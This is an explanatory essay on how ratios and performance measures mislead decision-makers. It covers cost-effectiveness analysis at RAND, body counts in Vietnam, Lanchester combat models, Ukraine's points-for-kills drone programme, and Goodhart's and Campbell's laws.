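For these reasons Hitch and McKean preferred to maximise gains minus costs, which automatically takes account of scale. But subtraction requires a common unit, and military problems usually don't have one. Hitch and McKean wrote in 1960 that nobody had a generally accepted way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from destroyed targets. Ratios are popular partly because anyone can divide targets by dollars without deciding what a target is worth.

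In McKean's example, though, the decision-maker only needs to know whether a target is worth more or less than $0.26 billion. A general who can't say whether a target is worth $1 billion or $5 billion can still choose the large system with confidence, provided that value does not depend on how many targets the force destroys.

Analysts can also leave the choice to whoever is responsible for it. Fox (1965), in *A Theory of Cost-Effectiveness for Military Systems Analysis*, argued that they should do this after presenting a schedule of options with their costs and effectiveness. McKean compared this to consumer research, which describes the features of several television sets and lets the buyer pick one. Hitch thought that analysts could sometimes do better by finding a measure that covered several aims or by inventing a new option that was nearly best on all of them.

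Hitch was also more willing than many analysts to use money as the common unit. In a May 1956 address on fallacies in operations research, the mathematician Bernard Koopman blamed some of the most glaring ones on using money to measure effort. Hitch replied that analysts probably made more mistakes by avoiding money. Many of them were scientists and engineers who preferred to count something tangible, such as man-hours or tons of steel, even when it did not suit the problem. Hitch called money imperfect but often adequate for comparing economic resources, and agreed that it was irrelevant in many problems, including Koopman's examples.

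Both men had a point. A count of man-hours can't show whether saving 100 hours of labour is worth another ton of steel, and prices give at least a rough answer. But *What Is the Best System?* had already warned that the dollar cost of a bombing campaign omits the lives lost, and that the true cost also depends on what else the country could have done with the resources.

### The best choice for one department

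Most people who choose among options are responsible for only one part of an organisation. McKean called making choices below the highest level "sub-optimization". He regarded it as unavoidable, since no chief executive or president can compare every possible use of every resource. But each department may adopt a test that suits its own work, and doing well on that test may make the whole organisation worse off.

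He gave the example of a sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense. Suppose the department spends $1 million and sells $20 million of goods, and a second million would bring in another $10 million. Its ratio would fall from 20 to 15, so by its own test it should not spend the money. But if the firm keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for production, the second million earns $2 million and raises profit by $1 million.

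Government offices are even freer to choose bad tests, because they have no profit figure to check those tests against. McKean mentions offices that judge themselves by licences granted per dollar or letters written per typist. An office can improve either figure without helping anyone, for instance by granting licences without checking the applications.

Even a department that looks only at costs can get them wrong. McKean argued that the cost of using something is what the organisation gives up by using it, which economists call opportunity cost. If a firm owns idle trucks, what it originally paid for them is irrelevant. Their cost is the sale price if the only alternative is to sell them, or their value to another department if that department could put them to better use.

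A choice can also have spillovers, which are costs or gains outside the department that makes it. McKean's delivery department might raise another department's freight bill, because once the trucks carry some of the goods, the rest no longer fill a railway carriage. It might also provide free advertising on the sides of the trucks. Invented figures show how these effects can change the decision:

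| Annual cost of delivery | Own trucks | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel, drivers and repairs, or rail charges | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Value of the trucks to another department | $25,000 | – |
| Extra freight costs in another department | $15,000 | – |
| Value of advertising on the trucks | −$5,000 | – |
| Cost to the whole firm | $105,000 | $100,000 |

The delivery department sees only the first row and thinks that the trucks save $30,000 a year. It has correctly found the cheapest method by its own accounts, but the trucks cost the whole firm $5,000 more than rail.

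McKean compared this with the difference between private and social costs. A factory that burns soft coal pays for the coal, but its neighbours pay higher laundry bills and perhaps doctors' bills. Economists often recommend making the factory pay for such damage, and organisations can similarly charge their departments for what they use. The US Navy, for instance, sold clothing, printing and sea transport to other military units instead of providing them free, so the units had to consider whether each purchase was worth the price.

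Marshall (1953), in *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, proved a simple case of the theorem behind Hitch's "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources, and referred readers to the economist Kenneth Arrow for a more general version. Arrow's theorems in welfare economics give conditions under which prices lead people who decide separately to an efficient allocation.

McKean did not think that prices always worked. If soldiers bought their clothes from an allowance, they would take better care of them, as the Defense Department would want. But if they had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, they might economise on those too.

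### Cost per kill

Spillovers also occur between weapons. In the 1950s analysts commonly compared the parts of an air defence system by cost per enemy "kill". Walsh (1957), of the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed, found in *Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness* that this measure seems suitable in many situations if the weapons do not affect each other. If they do, it can mislead unless the analyst calculates it from the performance of the whole defence.

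Suppose 100 bombers must pass through two identical belts of missiles, each of which costs $100 million and shoots down half of the bombers that reach it. The outer belt shoots down 50 bombers, at $2 million per kill, and the inner belt shoots down 25 of the remaining 50, at $4 million per kill. The two belts are equally useful. Either one alone would shoot down 50 bombers, and together they shoot down 75, so each adds 25 kills to the defence. But an official who had to close one belt and went by cost per kill would keep the outer one.

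Cost per kill is an even worse measure for equipment that doesn't shoot. Suppose a new radar would also cost $100 million and would let the same two belts shoot down 95 bombers instead of 75. The radar shoots down nothing itself, so its own cost per kill is infinite, but it adds 20 kills at $5 million each.

Walsh concluded that misleading comparisons of this kind "often exist". He based this on a simplified mathematical model of an attack, which shows how easily cost per kill can mislead but not how often it misled weapons buyers.

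A correct cost-per-kill figure can still lead to the wrong decision about scale. Watts notes that a defence able to stop 90 percent of atomic bombers would leave the country open to catastrophic destruction. If 100 bombers attacked, ten would get through, and each could destroy a city.

### Ships in harbour

Koopman's address and Hitch's reply in 1956 dealt mainly with how analysts choose their criteria. Hitch had already complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953) that analysts often took the first plausible measure that came to mind. He thought that analysts who used the wrong criterion were answering the wrong question.

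Hitch agreed with Koopman about two bad habits. "Authorititis" is letting the customer choose the criterion, though the customer may have little idea of what the choice implies. "Mechanitis" is having a computer find the best option under each measure anyone can think of, then taking something like a majority vote of the results, which gives good and bad measures equal weight.

Koopman and Hitch discussed the formations warships use to protect convoys from submarines. Koopman gave one measure for using these formations to attack submarines and another for using them to defend ships. Hitch replied that almost any practical problem involves both, and warned against finding the best formation for each purpose and then combining the two. If the best formation for attack sends the escorts far out and the best for defence keeps them close to the convoy, a formation halfway between may do neither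 job well.

The defensive measure was the probability of preventing submarines from getting through the screen of escorts, which favours keeping every ship in harbour. An analyst might rule that out by requiring the ships to sail, but the measure would then favour very dense screens. Because the navy has a limited number of escorts, dense screens mean few screens and perhaps too little shipping across the Atlantic. The analyst could add another constraint to deal with that.

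Hitch concluded from this that the criterion for a small problem should be consistent with the larger goal, which here was to increase the flow of shipping. He also concluded that a criterion is suspect if the analyst has to keep adding constraints to stop it from giving absurd answers. Each constraint removes an absurd answer that someone has noticed, but there may be others that no one has noticed.

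Constraints are not always a bad sign. A fixed budget, for example, can make a ratio safe to use. If the analyst in Hitch's example required a certain amount of shipping to cross each month and then looked for the fewest penetrations, the criterion would be fairly sensible. Morse and Kimball's percentage of ships lost has a similar weakness, since a navy can avoid losses by sending out no ships. The measure still worked well for them because they were comparing convoy sizes for cargo that had to cross anyway.

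By the 1960s the RAND economists had made lists of common errors, which Watts reproduces. Hitch and McKean named four in 1960: overlooking the absolute size of gains or costs, setting them at the wrong size, neglecting spillovers, and using the wrong concepts of cost or gain. McKean's 1964 list covers similar ground and adds four more:

- ignoring uncertainty
- ignoring time
- using an "overdetermined" test, such as the most damage for the least money, which asks for two things that usually conflict
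- applying a good criterion to the wrong problem

An analyst might avoid every error on the list except the last and still give useless advice.

### The air-base study

RAND's best-known study of the 1950s began in 1951, when the Air Force asked for help choosing overseas bases for its bombers. Congress had authorised $3.5 billion for air bases for the coming year, including $1.5 billion for bases abroad. The request seemed to be about climate, terrain and building costs, and Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant to RAND, nearly turned it down because it looked tedious.

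He took it on after realising that the location of the bases affected much more than the cost of building them. Bases close to the Soviet Union put the bombers within reach of their targets, but also within reach of Soviet bombers, a danger that would grow. Wohlstetter and his colleagues Fred Hoffman, Robert Lutz and Henry Rowen eventually compared four arrangements. In wartime, the bombers could operate from advanced bases overseas or from intermediate bases farther back. They could also operate from the United States and refuel on the way, either in the air or at overseas staging bases.

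The Air Force already planned to use advanced bases, from which the bombers had the shortest distance to fly. Refuelling in the air kept bombers away from vulnerable bases but was very expensive. A B-47 could attack targets 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling. According to Watts, using tankers to extend that distance to 3,600 miles tripled the cost of the basing system, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten.

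The choice of criterion can therefore decide which arrangement looks best. The following numbers are invented, and leave out the intermediate bases:

| Arrangement | Bombers the budget can support | Share destroyed in a surprise attack | Bombers left to retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | 600 | 80% | 120 |
| US bases, refuelling in the air | 200 | 20% | 160 |
| US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | 450 | 30% | 315 |

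The advanced bases are the best choice for getting the most bombers for the money, and refuelling in the air is the best choice for keeping the share destroyed small. Refuelling on the ground is second on both counts but leaves by far the most bombers able to strike back.

Wohlstetter's team also recommended this arrangement in their 1954 report. They had come to judge the options mainly by whether enough bombers would survive a surprise atomic attack to retaliate effectively. Watts's evidence that this became the main criterion comes partly from Marshall, who told him so in 2016, more than sixty years later. But Marshall's account fits the report, which puts great weight on the vulnerability of the bases.

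The team wanted an arrangement that would work reasonably well in very different circumstances, including a catastrophe, and would not cost too much, rather than an exact optimum. They gave the Air Force about 92 briefings during the work. The Air Force adopted the main recommendation, and Quade, by then an editor of RAND's lectures, credited the study with saving a billion dollars in planned construction. Nobody can check the study's central claim against events, because the Soviet attack never came.

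Marshall later said Wohlstetter's "crucial invention" was staying open to the possibility that his first ideas about the criterion were wrong. Paxson's team settled on maximising damage in a single strike, and could not determine from an enormous number of calculations whether that was the right thing to maximise.

Even after the air-base study, RAND's own people disagreed about how useful such analyses were. Alchian and Kessel (1954), in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, warned that they might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the conditions in which people used them changed. Quade and Boucher (1968), in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, held instead that systems analysis, whatever its weaknesses, gave more useful and reliable results than any alternative. These positions are closer than they sound, since an analysis can be better than guesswork when used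 carefully and still do harm when officials take its answer on trust.

This history is part of Watts's case that no general method for choosing criteria exists. Hitch and McKean did have a general rule, to maximise gains minus costs, but someone who applies it still has to decide what to count as a gain and what each gain is worth. Wohlstetter could have applied the rule at the start of his study, but he would have been using it to compare building sites. Watts accepts that costs and benefits may seem common to all his cases when one looks only at overall results, but he finds that very different factors drove those results.

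## Kill ratios as a measure of success in war, from Vietnam to Ukraine

Analysts in the Second World War mostly used exchange ratios to compare ways of running an operation, whereas American commanders in Vietnam used the number of enemy dead to judge whether they were winning the war. History News Network traces the body count to the stalemate in the later years of the Korean War, when neither side was taking much territory.

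### The crossover point

In Vietnam the United States fought the North Vietnamese army and the National Liberation Front (NLF), the communist-led insurgents in the South. Washington never let its forces launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos. As *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history, explains, the military therefore pinned much of its hope on attrition. It would kill or disable communist soldiers in South Vietnam faster than the enemy could replace them. The rate of loss at which this begins is the "crossover point":

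monthly change in enemy strength = recruits and reinforcements − losses

Beyond that point the enemy's strength would shrink, and if it shrank far enough the communists might give up.

The idea had a basis in respected military theory. In *Systems Analysis Problems of Limited War*, Weiss adopted the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's view that countries make peace when success looks improbable or seems to require too much sacrifice. Weiss concluded that the aim in a long, limited war is "a favorable trade of military resources", which strengthens one's own side relative to the enemy and makes success require more sacrifice than the enemy will accept.

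A good kill ratio doesn't show that the enemy has passed the crossover point. Suppose the enemy can replace 10,000 men a month. In January the Americans lose 1,000 men and kill 8,000, a ratio of 8. In February American losses triple to 3,000 and enemy deaths rise to 12,000, a ratio of 4. The enemy force grows by 2,000 men in January and shrinks by 2,000 in February, so attrition works only in the month with the worse ratio.

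### Two numbers that nobody knew

To tell whether it had reached the crossover point, the US headquarters in Vietnam, MACV, needed to know the enemy's losses and strength. It estimated losses mainly by counting bodies on the battlefield. For every 100 known dead, it added 28 men (35 by 1967) who it assumed would later die of their wounds or be permanently disabled, so any exaggeration in the body count also inflated this estimate.

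Body counts were often exaggerated. Officers who reported low counts hurt their chances of promotion, and some counted dead civilians as soldiers or made up a number. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the US forces against Iraq in 1991, recalled being asked for a count over the radio after a battle. When he said he had none, the caller told him to make one up, and he would eventually offer a figure such as 250. Men who had served as generals in Vietnam later called the counts "a fake" and "often blatant lies".

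Even so, *The War in Numbers* argues that the total count of enemy losses may have been about right. The Americans relied heavily on bombs and artillery and could seldom inspect the targets afterwards. Other communist soldiers died of disease, or their comrades carried their bodies away. These uncounted deaths roughly equalled the falsely reported ones, and perhaps exceeded them. But the army was using the counts to judge battalion commanders, and errors that cancel out over a whole war may not cancel out for a single battalion.

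MACV also undercounted deaths on its own side. Late in 1967 it discovered that its figures had left out South Vietnamese soldiers who reached medical care and then died. Including them raised the count of South Vietnamese soldiers killed in 1966 from 9,469 to 11,953. That correction alone would lower the ratio of enemy to South Vietnamese dead by about a fifth.

The estimates of enemy strength were worse. In the summer of 1967 the official total was 297,000, but the lowest figure MACV's analysts could justify was well over 400,000. General William Westmoreland, who commanded MACV, and his deputy Creighton Abrams feared how the press would react and suggested leaving out the NLF's militias. In October MACV dropped the militias and the political organisation from the total, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852 even though the figures for guerrillas and support troops rose. Anyone who compared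 the two totals without reading the definitions would have thought the enemy had shrunk by about 60,000.

MACV also missed a real increase. When the communists launched the Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968, it listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it admitted that the actual number had been 93,501.

### An enemy who chose when to fight

Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two former Pentagon analysts, argued in 1971 that the enemy began most engagements and so could set his own rate of loss. This was the main problem, and better counting would not have solved it. According to the military-history blog Weapons and Warfare, the CIA had similarly predicted that the communists would avoid major confrontations, and they could withdraw to sanctuaries in Cambodia, Laos and North Vietnam if their losses became unbearable.

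Suppose the enemy receives 10,000 replacements a month and loses 12,000 men a month at his usual rate of attack. He is past the crossover point, because his losses exceed his replacements. If he makes a quarter fewer attacks and his losses fall in proportion, he loses 9,000 men a month and his army starts to grow again. He can continue at this lower rate for as long as he is willing to wait.

American casualties fit this account fairly well. The two worst months for US combat deaths, May 1968 (2,169) and February 1968 (2,124), were both months of communist offensives.

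The enemy could also change how fast he replaced his losses. *Crossover Points* describes a meeting at which Westmoreland asked President Lyndon Johnson for more than two extra divisions, which would bring the US force to 565,000. Westmoreland thought he could then win, though it might take three more years or longer, and that another 100,000 men might shorten this by a year. Johnson asked him, "When we add divisions, can't the enemy add divisions?"

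### From losses to control

The United States wanted a South Vietnamese government that could control its own country. From 1967 it measured that control more directly with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which sorted hamlets into six categories. In the top three, A to C, the government had at least reasonably secure control. The shares below come from the counts in *The War in Numbers*.

| Date | Hamlets rated | Share in categories A to C |
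|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 11,830 | 40% |
| January 1968 | 11,846 | 45% |
| May 1968 | 11,563 | 40% |
| January 1969 | 11,347 | 60% |
| Early 1970 | 11,340 | 81% |

These ratings were also too favourable, because the officers who influenced them benefited when their areas seemed to be doing well. *The War in Numbers* still describes them as probably more realistic than the body count or the estimates of enemy strength.

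According to Stars and Stripes, the American plan in 1967 was to kill enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced, and rising body counts were the measure of success. The South Vietnamese government's share of hamlets rose by five percentage points that year, but the Tet Offensive wiped out the gain. Escobar, a US Army major who studied Westmoreland's 1967 operations, concludes that attrition failed because it made the countryside less secure and alienated the population without affecting the communists. The hamlet ratings don't show a loss of security that year, but their bias could have hidden one.

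The figures after Tet are more favourable to attrition. Very heavy casualties in their 1968 offensives seriously weakened the communists, and the government then gained far more hamlets than it had lost. So killing enemy soldiers probably did help the government extend its control. But that control was often thin. Officials were deliberately spreading it over as many hamlets as possible, and in early 1970 fewer than 4 percent of hamlets were in category A, where the government had essentially eliminated the NLF.

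### Why commanders counted anyway

Gartner and Myers (1994), in *Body counts and "success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars*, link the use of body counts to the lack of a moving front line. An army fighting for territory can report how far it has advanced and which towns it has taken. Commanders in Vietnam, and in Korea after the spring of 1951, had no such measure but still had to show whether they were making progress.

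Some alternatives to kill ratios were no better. In 1964 American advisers judged South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols therefore went where boats were densest and neglected areas where they were more likely to find the NLF.

Loss figures could also give useful warnings. In the early 1960s officials paid most attention to the ratio of each side's personnel losses and the ratio of weapons captured. The weapons ratio was more reliable because it didn't depend on counting bodies. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used this kind of statistic to show that the war was going badly. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense and the man who most wanted statistics, was furious and asked the Secretary of State to make sure it never happened again.

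The United States and South Vietnam lost the war even though far more people died on the communist side. Vietnam's government has since put the communist dead at 1.1 million. Hostile action killed about 47,000 Americans and, from 1965 to 1972, about 171,000 South Vietnamese personnel. These figures give a ratio of roughly five communist dead for each American or South Vietnamese. The true ratio was lower, because the South Vietnamese figure leaves out other years and other causes of death. The communist figure is also only a rough estimate.

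### Winning the ratio and losing the battle

A side can have the better kill ratio and still lose even if it counts perfectly and the enemy can't withdraw. Lanchester's model of battle, known as the square law, shows how. Suppose Blue has 100 units and Red has 210, but each Blue unit is four times as effective. If B and R are the numbers left, then

dB/dt = −R and dR/dt = −4B

This time 4B² − R² stays constant, at its starting value of 4 × 100² − 210² = −4,100. When Blue has no units left, R² must be 4,100, so Red has about 64 units. Red has lost about 146 units and Blue 100.

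| Blue units left | Red units left | Red losses per Blue loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 210 | – |
| 50 | 119 | 1.83 |
| 25 | 81 | 1.72 |
| 0 | 64 | 1.46 |

Blue has the better kill ratio at every stage of the battle but is still destroyed. Red started with 2.1 times as many units, so to win a fight to the finish Blue has to kill more than 2.1 Red units for each one it loses. With 110 units instead of 100, Blue would win with about 33 left and a kill ratio of 2.7. A kill ratio therefore means little unless it is compared with the number of enemy units for each friendly one.

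### How many troops to send

Commanders can also use losses to decide how large a force to commit. Taylor (1977), in *Optimal Commitment of Forces in Some Lanchester-Type Combat Models*, compared three criteria for a side that has enough troops to win:

- its own losses
- its own losses divided by the enemy's (the inverse of the exchange ratio)
- its own losses minus the enemy's

The commander wants each of these to be as small as possible. Two earlier analysts had called the ratio and the difference "almost equivalent". Taylor, at the Naval Postgraduate School, showed that whether they are depends on how the battle ends.

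If the enemy stops fighting when his force falls to a fixed size, all three criteria favour sending the same number of troops. The enemy's losses are the same however many troops the victor sends, so only the victor's own losses can be reduced. If the enemy stops when he is outnumbered by a fixed ratio, the criteria can disagree, because a larger force makes him give up sooner, with more of his troops alive.

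Taylor calculated an example in which both sides are equally effective and the enemy starts with 100 units and gives up when outnumbered by about 3.2 to 1. The table gives some of the results, with the ratio inverted to match the exchange ratio.

| Units committed | Own losses | Enemy losses | Exchange ratio | Own minus enemy losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50.1 | 77.9 | 1.6 | −27.8 |
| 144 | 34.7 | 65.3 | 1.9 | −30.7 |
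| 200 | 17.4 | 42.3 | 2.4 | −24.8 |
| 224 | 12.8 | 33.3 | 2.6 | −20.5 |

A commander who wants to minimize his own losses or get the best exchange ratio should send 224 units, or more if he has them, while one who wants to maximize the difference between enemy losses and his own should send about 144. The smaller force loses 22 more units than the larger one and destroys 32 more of the enemy's. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the enemy's survivors will return to fight and how hard it would be for each side to replace its losses. Using the difference means valuing an enemy unit exactly as much as one of the commander's own, which few commanders would accept if asked directly.

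A commander can also reduce his own losses without improving the exchange ratio. In another of Taylor's examples, which behaves like a series of duels, the victor's losses fall from 83 to 33 as he commits more troops, while the exchange ratio stays at 1.

Taylor also found that sending as many troops as possible isn't always best, because extra troops add firepower but also give the enemy's artillery and other supporting weapons more to hit. He cautioned that such findings are no more valid than the models behind them. *Models, Data, and War* (Stockfisch, 1975), a RAND review of combat models, found that the military had tested few of the models' assumptions. One organisation might take another's unverified results as fact and feed them into its own model. Stockfisch advised anyone who sees a figure such as a kill ratio to ask first whether somebody measured it or a model produced it.

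### Points for kills in Ukraine

Ukraine now directly rewards its military units for verified kills. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme (also called ePoints), units submit videos of their strikes, and government analysts check them and award points that the units can spend on drones, ground robots and other equipment in an online market. The programme began as a pilot in August 2024, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025). By August 2026, units had ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year, according to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026).

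The government has changed the values repeatedly. A destroyed tank was originally worth 40 points and an infantryman two, according to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, or three, according to Shevko. Shevko reports that some drone crews chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. After heated meetings between commanders, the value of an infantryman rose to six points and later to 12. Starting from the two-point figure, these increases reduced the value of a tank from 20 infantrymen to slightly more than three.

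Reports disagree about the point values and when they changed. Firstpost, citing the *New York Times*, says the increase to 12 points came in May 2025, while The Kyiv Independent says the government doubled the points for personnel in September. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives a tank only eight points, but Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*, still gives 40. The full list is secret, so outsiders can't check which reports are correct.

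Later changes to the points system rewarded more than kills. From December 2025 units could earn points for evacuating wounded soldiers with ground robots, according to UNN's *From December 1, the "ePoints" system for the military will start operating*. In March 2026 the Defence Ministry added a bonus for new ways of using unmanned systems. In April it made a Russian drone operator worth twice as many points as an infantryman. Army officer Oleksandr Karpiuk had complained a year earlier that a skilled Russian operator was worth only 3.2 points, although operators were a far greater threat to Ukrainian troops.

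Soldiers have described other problems to Shevko and the BBC:

- Some units hit vehicles that were already disabled, or spend time trying to claim each other's strikes.
- Some withhold intelligence from their neighbours, or move drones from quiet sectors to busy ones and leave positions exposed.
- A strike without good video earns nothing, which penalises missions deep behind Russian lines.
- Units that already have many drones earn the points to buy more, while new units struggle to catch up.

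The last of these is defensible, since one of the programme's aims is to send equipment to the units that use it best. But a unit's past score is a weak predictor of where drones will be needed next, because a unit that earned few points in a quiet sector last month may be attacked tomorrow.

Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blames selfish commanders rather than the programme, and says they are a minority. He describes two units that disputed a destroyed vehicle because each commander wanted the other to have the points. Another commander, quoted in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*, says competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. The programme also supplements central supply instead of replacing it. According to Shevko, only about a fifth of the drones in many units come from points, which limits the harm a badly chosen value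 can do.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the programme as digital minister and is now defence minister, says that raising the points for personnel "paid off". The Independent reports that units in the programme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025. *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) gives Fedorov's figure for March 2026 as over 35,300 killed or seriously wounded. The points may have contributed to the increase, but Russia was also sending large numbers of men forward in costly attacks, and its losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less cover. UNITED24 Media (2025) reports that confirmed kills doubled in the programme's first ten months. More than 400 units had joined by then, and more units sending in more videos would raise the number of confirmed kills even if the units fought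 no better than before.

### A crossover point for Russia

Ukraine has also revived the theory of attrition. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of inflicting about 50,000 losses a month on Russia, so that its losses would exceed the reinforcements it could send. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports Fedorov's claim in May that for five months in a row Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise.

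Ukraine has much better evidence than MACV had, because film of each strike is harder to invent than a number given over the radio. But its figures still depend on what counts as a loss. Emil Kastehelmi, a military analyst in Finland, points out that they combine the dead with the wounded, some of whom may return to the front. Suppose Russia loses 35,000 men a month and recruits 32,000. Its army seems to shrink by 3,000 a month. If a fifth of the men lost recover and return to the front, the permanent loss is only 28,000 and the army grows by 4,000.

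Other analysts quoted by The Washington Post think attrition is having an effect but doubt it will decide the war. Michael Kofman says that Russia can't build up reserves at this rate of loss, but that killing infantry won't be enough to win. Franz-Stefan Gady thinks Russia has probably been losing more men than it recruits, but he sees little change in the size of its forces.

Changes in territory are a partial check on kill ratios as a measure of success. Russia took 4,336 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, despite its heavy losses. In the spring of 2026 Ukraine recaptured nearly 189 square kilometres in 30 days, according to figures from *The Economist* cited in NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*. In that month, at least, Russia lost ground as well as troops.

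### The price of stopping a drone

In air defence, the usual ratio is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an interceptor with the price of the drone it destroys. If a $1 million missile shoots down a $50,000 drone, the defender has spent 20 times as much as the attacker. The ratio matters in a long war because such an imbalance may exhaust the defender's budget, but it is a poor guide to whether to shoot at a particular drone.

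Suppose the $50,000 drone is flying towards a power station and would cause $15 million of damage on average if nobody fired at it. The defenders can use the missile, which has a 90 percent chance of stopping the drone, or a small $10,000 interceptor drone, which has a 60 percent chance. All these figures are invented.

| Choice | Interceptor price ÷ drone price | Damage prevented | Gain if missiles are plentiful | Gain if this is the last missile |
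|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 20 | $13.5 million | $12.5 million | −$14.5 million |
| Interceptor drone | 0.2 | $9 million | About $9 million | About $9 million |
| Hold fire | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the defenders can easily replace the missile, it is the best choice despite its terrible cost-exchange ratio. It costs $950,000 more than the attacking drone, but it prevents $13.5 million of damage to the drone's target.

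The last column assumes that the defenders have one missile left and expect a ballistic missile attack the next day. Only their remaining missile could stop it, with a 70 percent chance of preventing $40 million of damage. Keeping the missile is therefore worth $28 million, and this opportunity cost replaces its purchase price in the calculation. Firing it at the drone would be a mistake, and the interceptor drone becomes the best choice. The cost-exchange ratio also favours the interceptor drone, but it would do so however many missiles were left.

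If the attacking drone were heading for an empty field, the defenders should hold fire. Firing even the interceptor drone would waste $10,000, despite its excellent cost-exchange ratio.

Weiss wrote in the 1960s that dollars can largely serve as a common measure of military resources in peacetime. But in a war that uses up both pilots and aircraft, a country may be able to replace the aircraft sooner because pilots take so long to train. He therefore thought commanders should weigh how replaceable a resource is as well as what it costs.

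Ukraine's points scheme now also covers air defence. On 4 December 2026 the Defence Ministry announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times as many points for hitting Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones as for hitting propeller-driven ones. The ministry wants units to use newer equipment such as high-speed interceptor drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defence Ministry incentivizes troops to destroy Geran drones*. The multiplier depends on the type of drone, with no mention of its intended target.

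## How people respond to being judged by a measure, from 1956

Officers in Vietnam inflated body counts because their promotions depended on them, and some Ukrainian drone crews chased whichever targets earned the most points. By the 1950s, researchers had noticed that measures also changed how people behaved in civilian offices. Economists later worked out when this makes a measure harmful and when the measure is still worth having.

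### Ridgway's employment office

In 1956 V. F. Ridgway published an article on the side effects of measuring performance. James Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, summarises its cases. In one, a public employment office judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they held as many as they could and spent too little time finding jobs for the people they interviewed.

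Adding more measures, such as the number of people placed in jobs, is the obvious remedy, but it leaves the interviewers to guess how much each measure counts and whether one more placement makes up for five fewer interviews. A composite score settles this by weighting each measure. The weights may be wrong, though, and anything outside the score still counts for nothing. Ridgway found that single, multiple and composite measures had all harmed organisations in some cases.

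According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, he also argued that a measure could change behaviour even if managers collect it purely for information, because people will probably treat it as a definition of what matters in their job. He still considered such measures useful. Ness Labs' *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"* quotes a passage in which he objected to their indiscriminate use and warned that "the cure is sometimes worse than the disease".

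### Goodhart's law and its relatives

Charles Goodhart worked on monetary policy as an economist at the Bank of England. The Bank's economists had fitted equations that related the amount of money people held to incomes, prices and interest rates. If these relationships were stable, the authorities could hope to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. An early study at the Bank concluded that the equations were accurate enough to be a useful guide. In 1974 Hacche re-examined them against more recent experience in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. The Bank had loosened its controls on lending in 1971, and since then the equation for broad money (cash plus most bank deposits) had become badly inaccurate.

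At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He later recalled in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he meant this as a humorous, throwaway line. Some weakening of these regularities was unsurprising after the oil shock and property crash of 1973–74, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures of money that governments had chosen as targets. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper from 1986, describes a later comparison of several developed economies, which similarly found that in each country the targeted measure of money related to the economy differently from the other measures.

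Suppose a government limits the growth of bank deposits because spending has always risen with them. Banks and their customers can move some of their business into accounts that the official definition leaves out. Deposits then grow more slowly while people spend as much as before. Nobody has falsified anything, and the customers may not know that the government has a target.

Steven Kerr's complaint, also from 1975, was about rewards. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an updated version of the original article, Kerr (1995) argues that people find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or pretend to, often to the virtual exclusion of everything else. One example is a university that hopes for good teaching but promotes people for their research. No statistical relationship has to break down for this to happen. The university may already know that a list of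 publications is a poor guide to teaching.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that rewarding one thing while hoping for another is often sensible, because many organisations have to serve two contradictory goals. A university that rewards research and relies on professional pride for teaching may get a reasonable amount of both, depending on how much pride its lecturers have.

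*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), by the psychologist Donald Campbell, discusses how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell presented a version of it in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's remark. He claimed that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it should be monitoring. This is now called Campbell's law. In one of his cases, contractors in Texarkana, whose fees depended on struggling pupils' gains in test scores, taught the pupils the answers to particular questions on the final test. As a result, the scores no longer showed what the pupils had learned, and the pupils missed lessons that they might have learned from.

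Goodhart's law is now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, was discussing the official audits of British universities. One of her examples is the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well as more people expect them to get it. Her sentence is much stronger than the earlier claims. Goodhart said only that regularities tend to collapse, and Campbell described a pressure that grows with the importance of the indicator.

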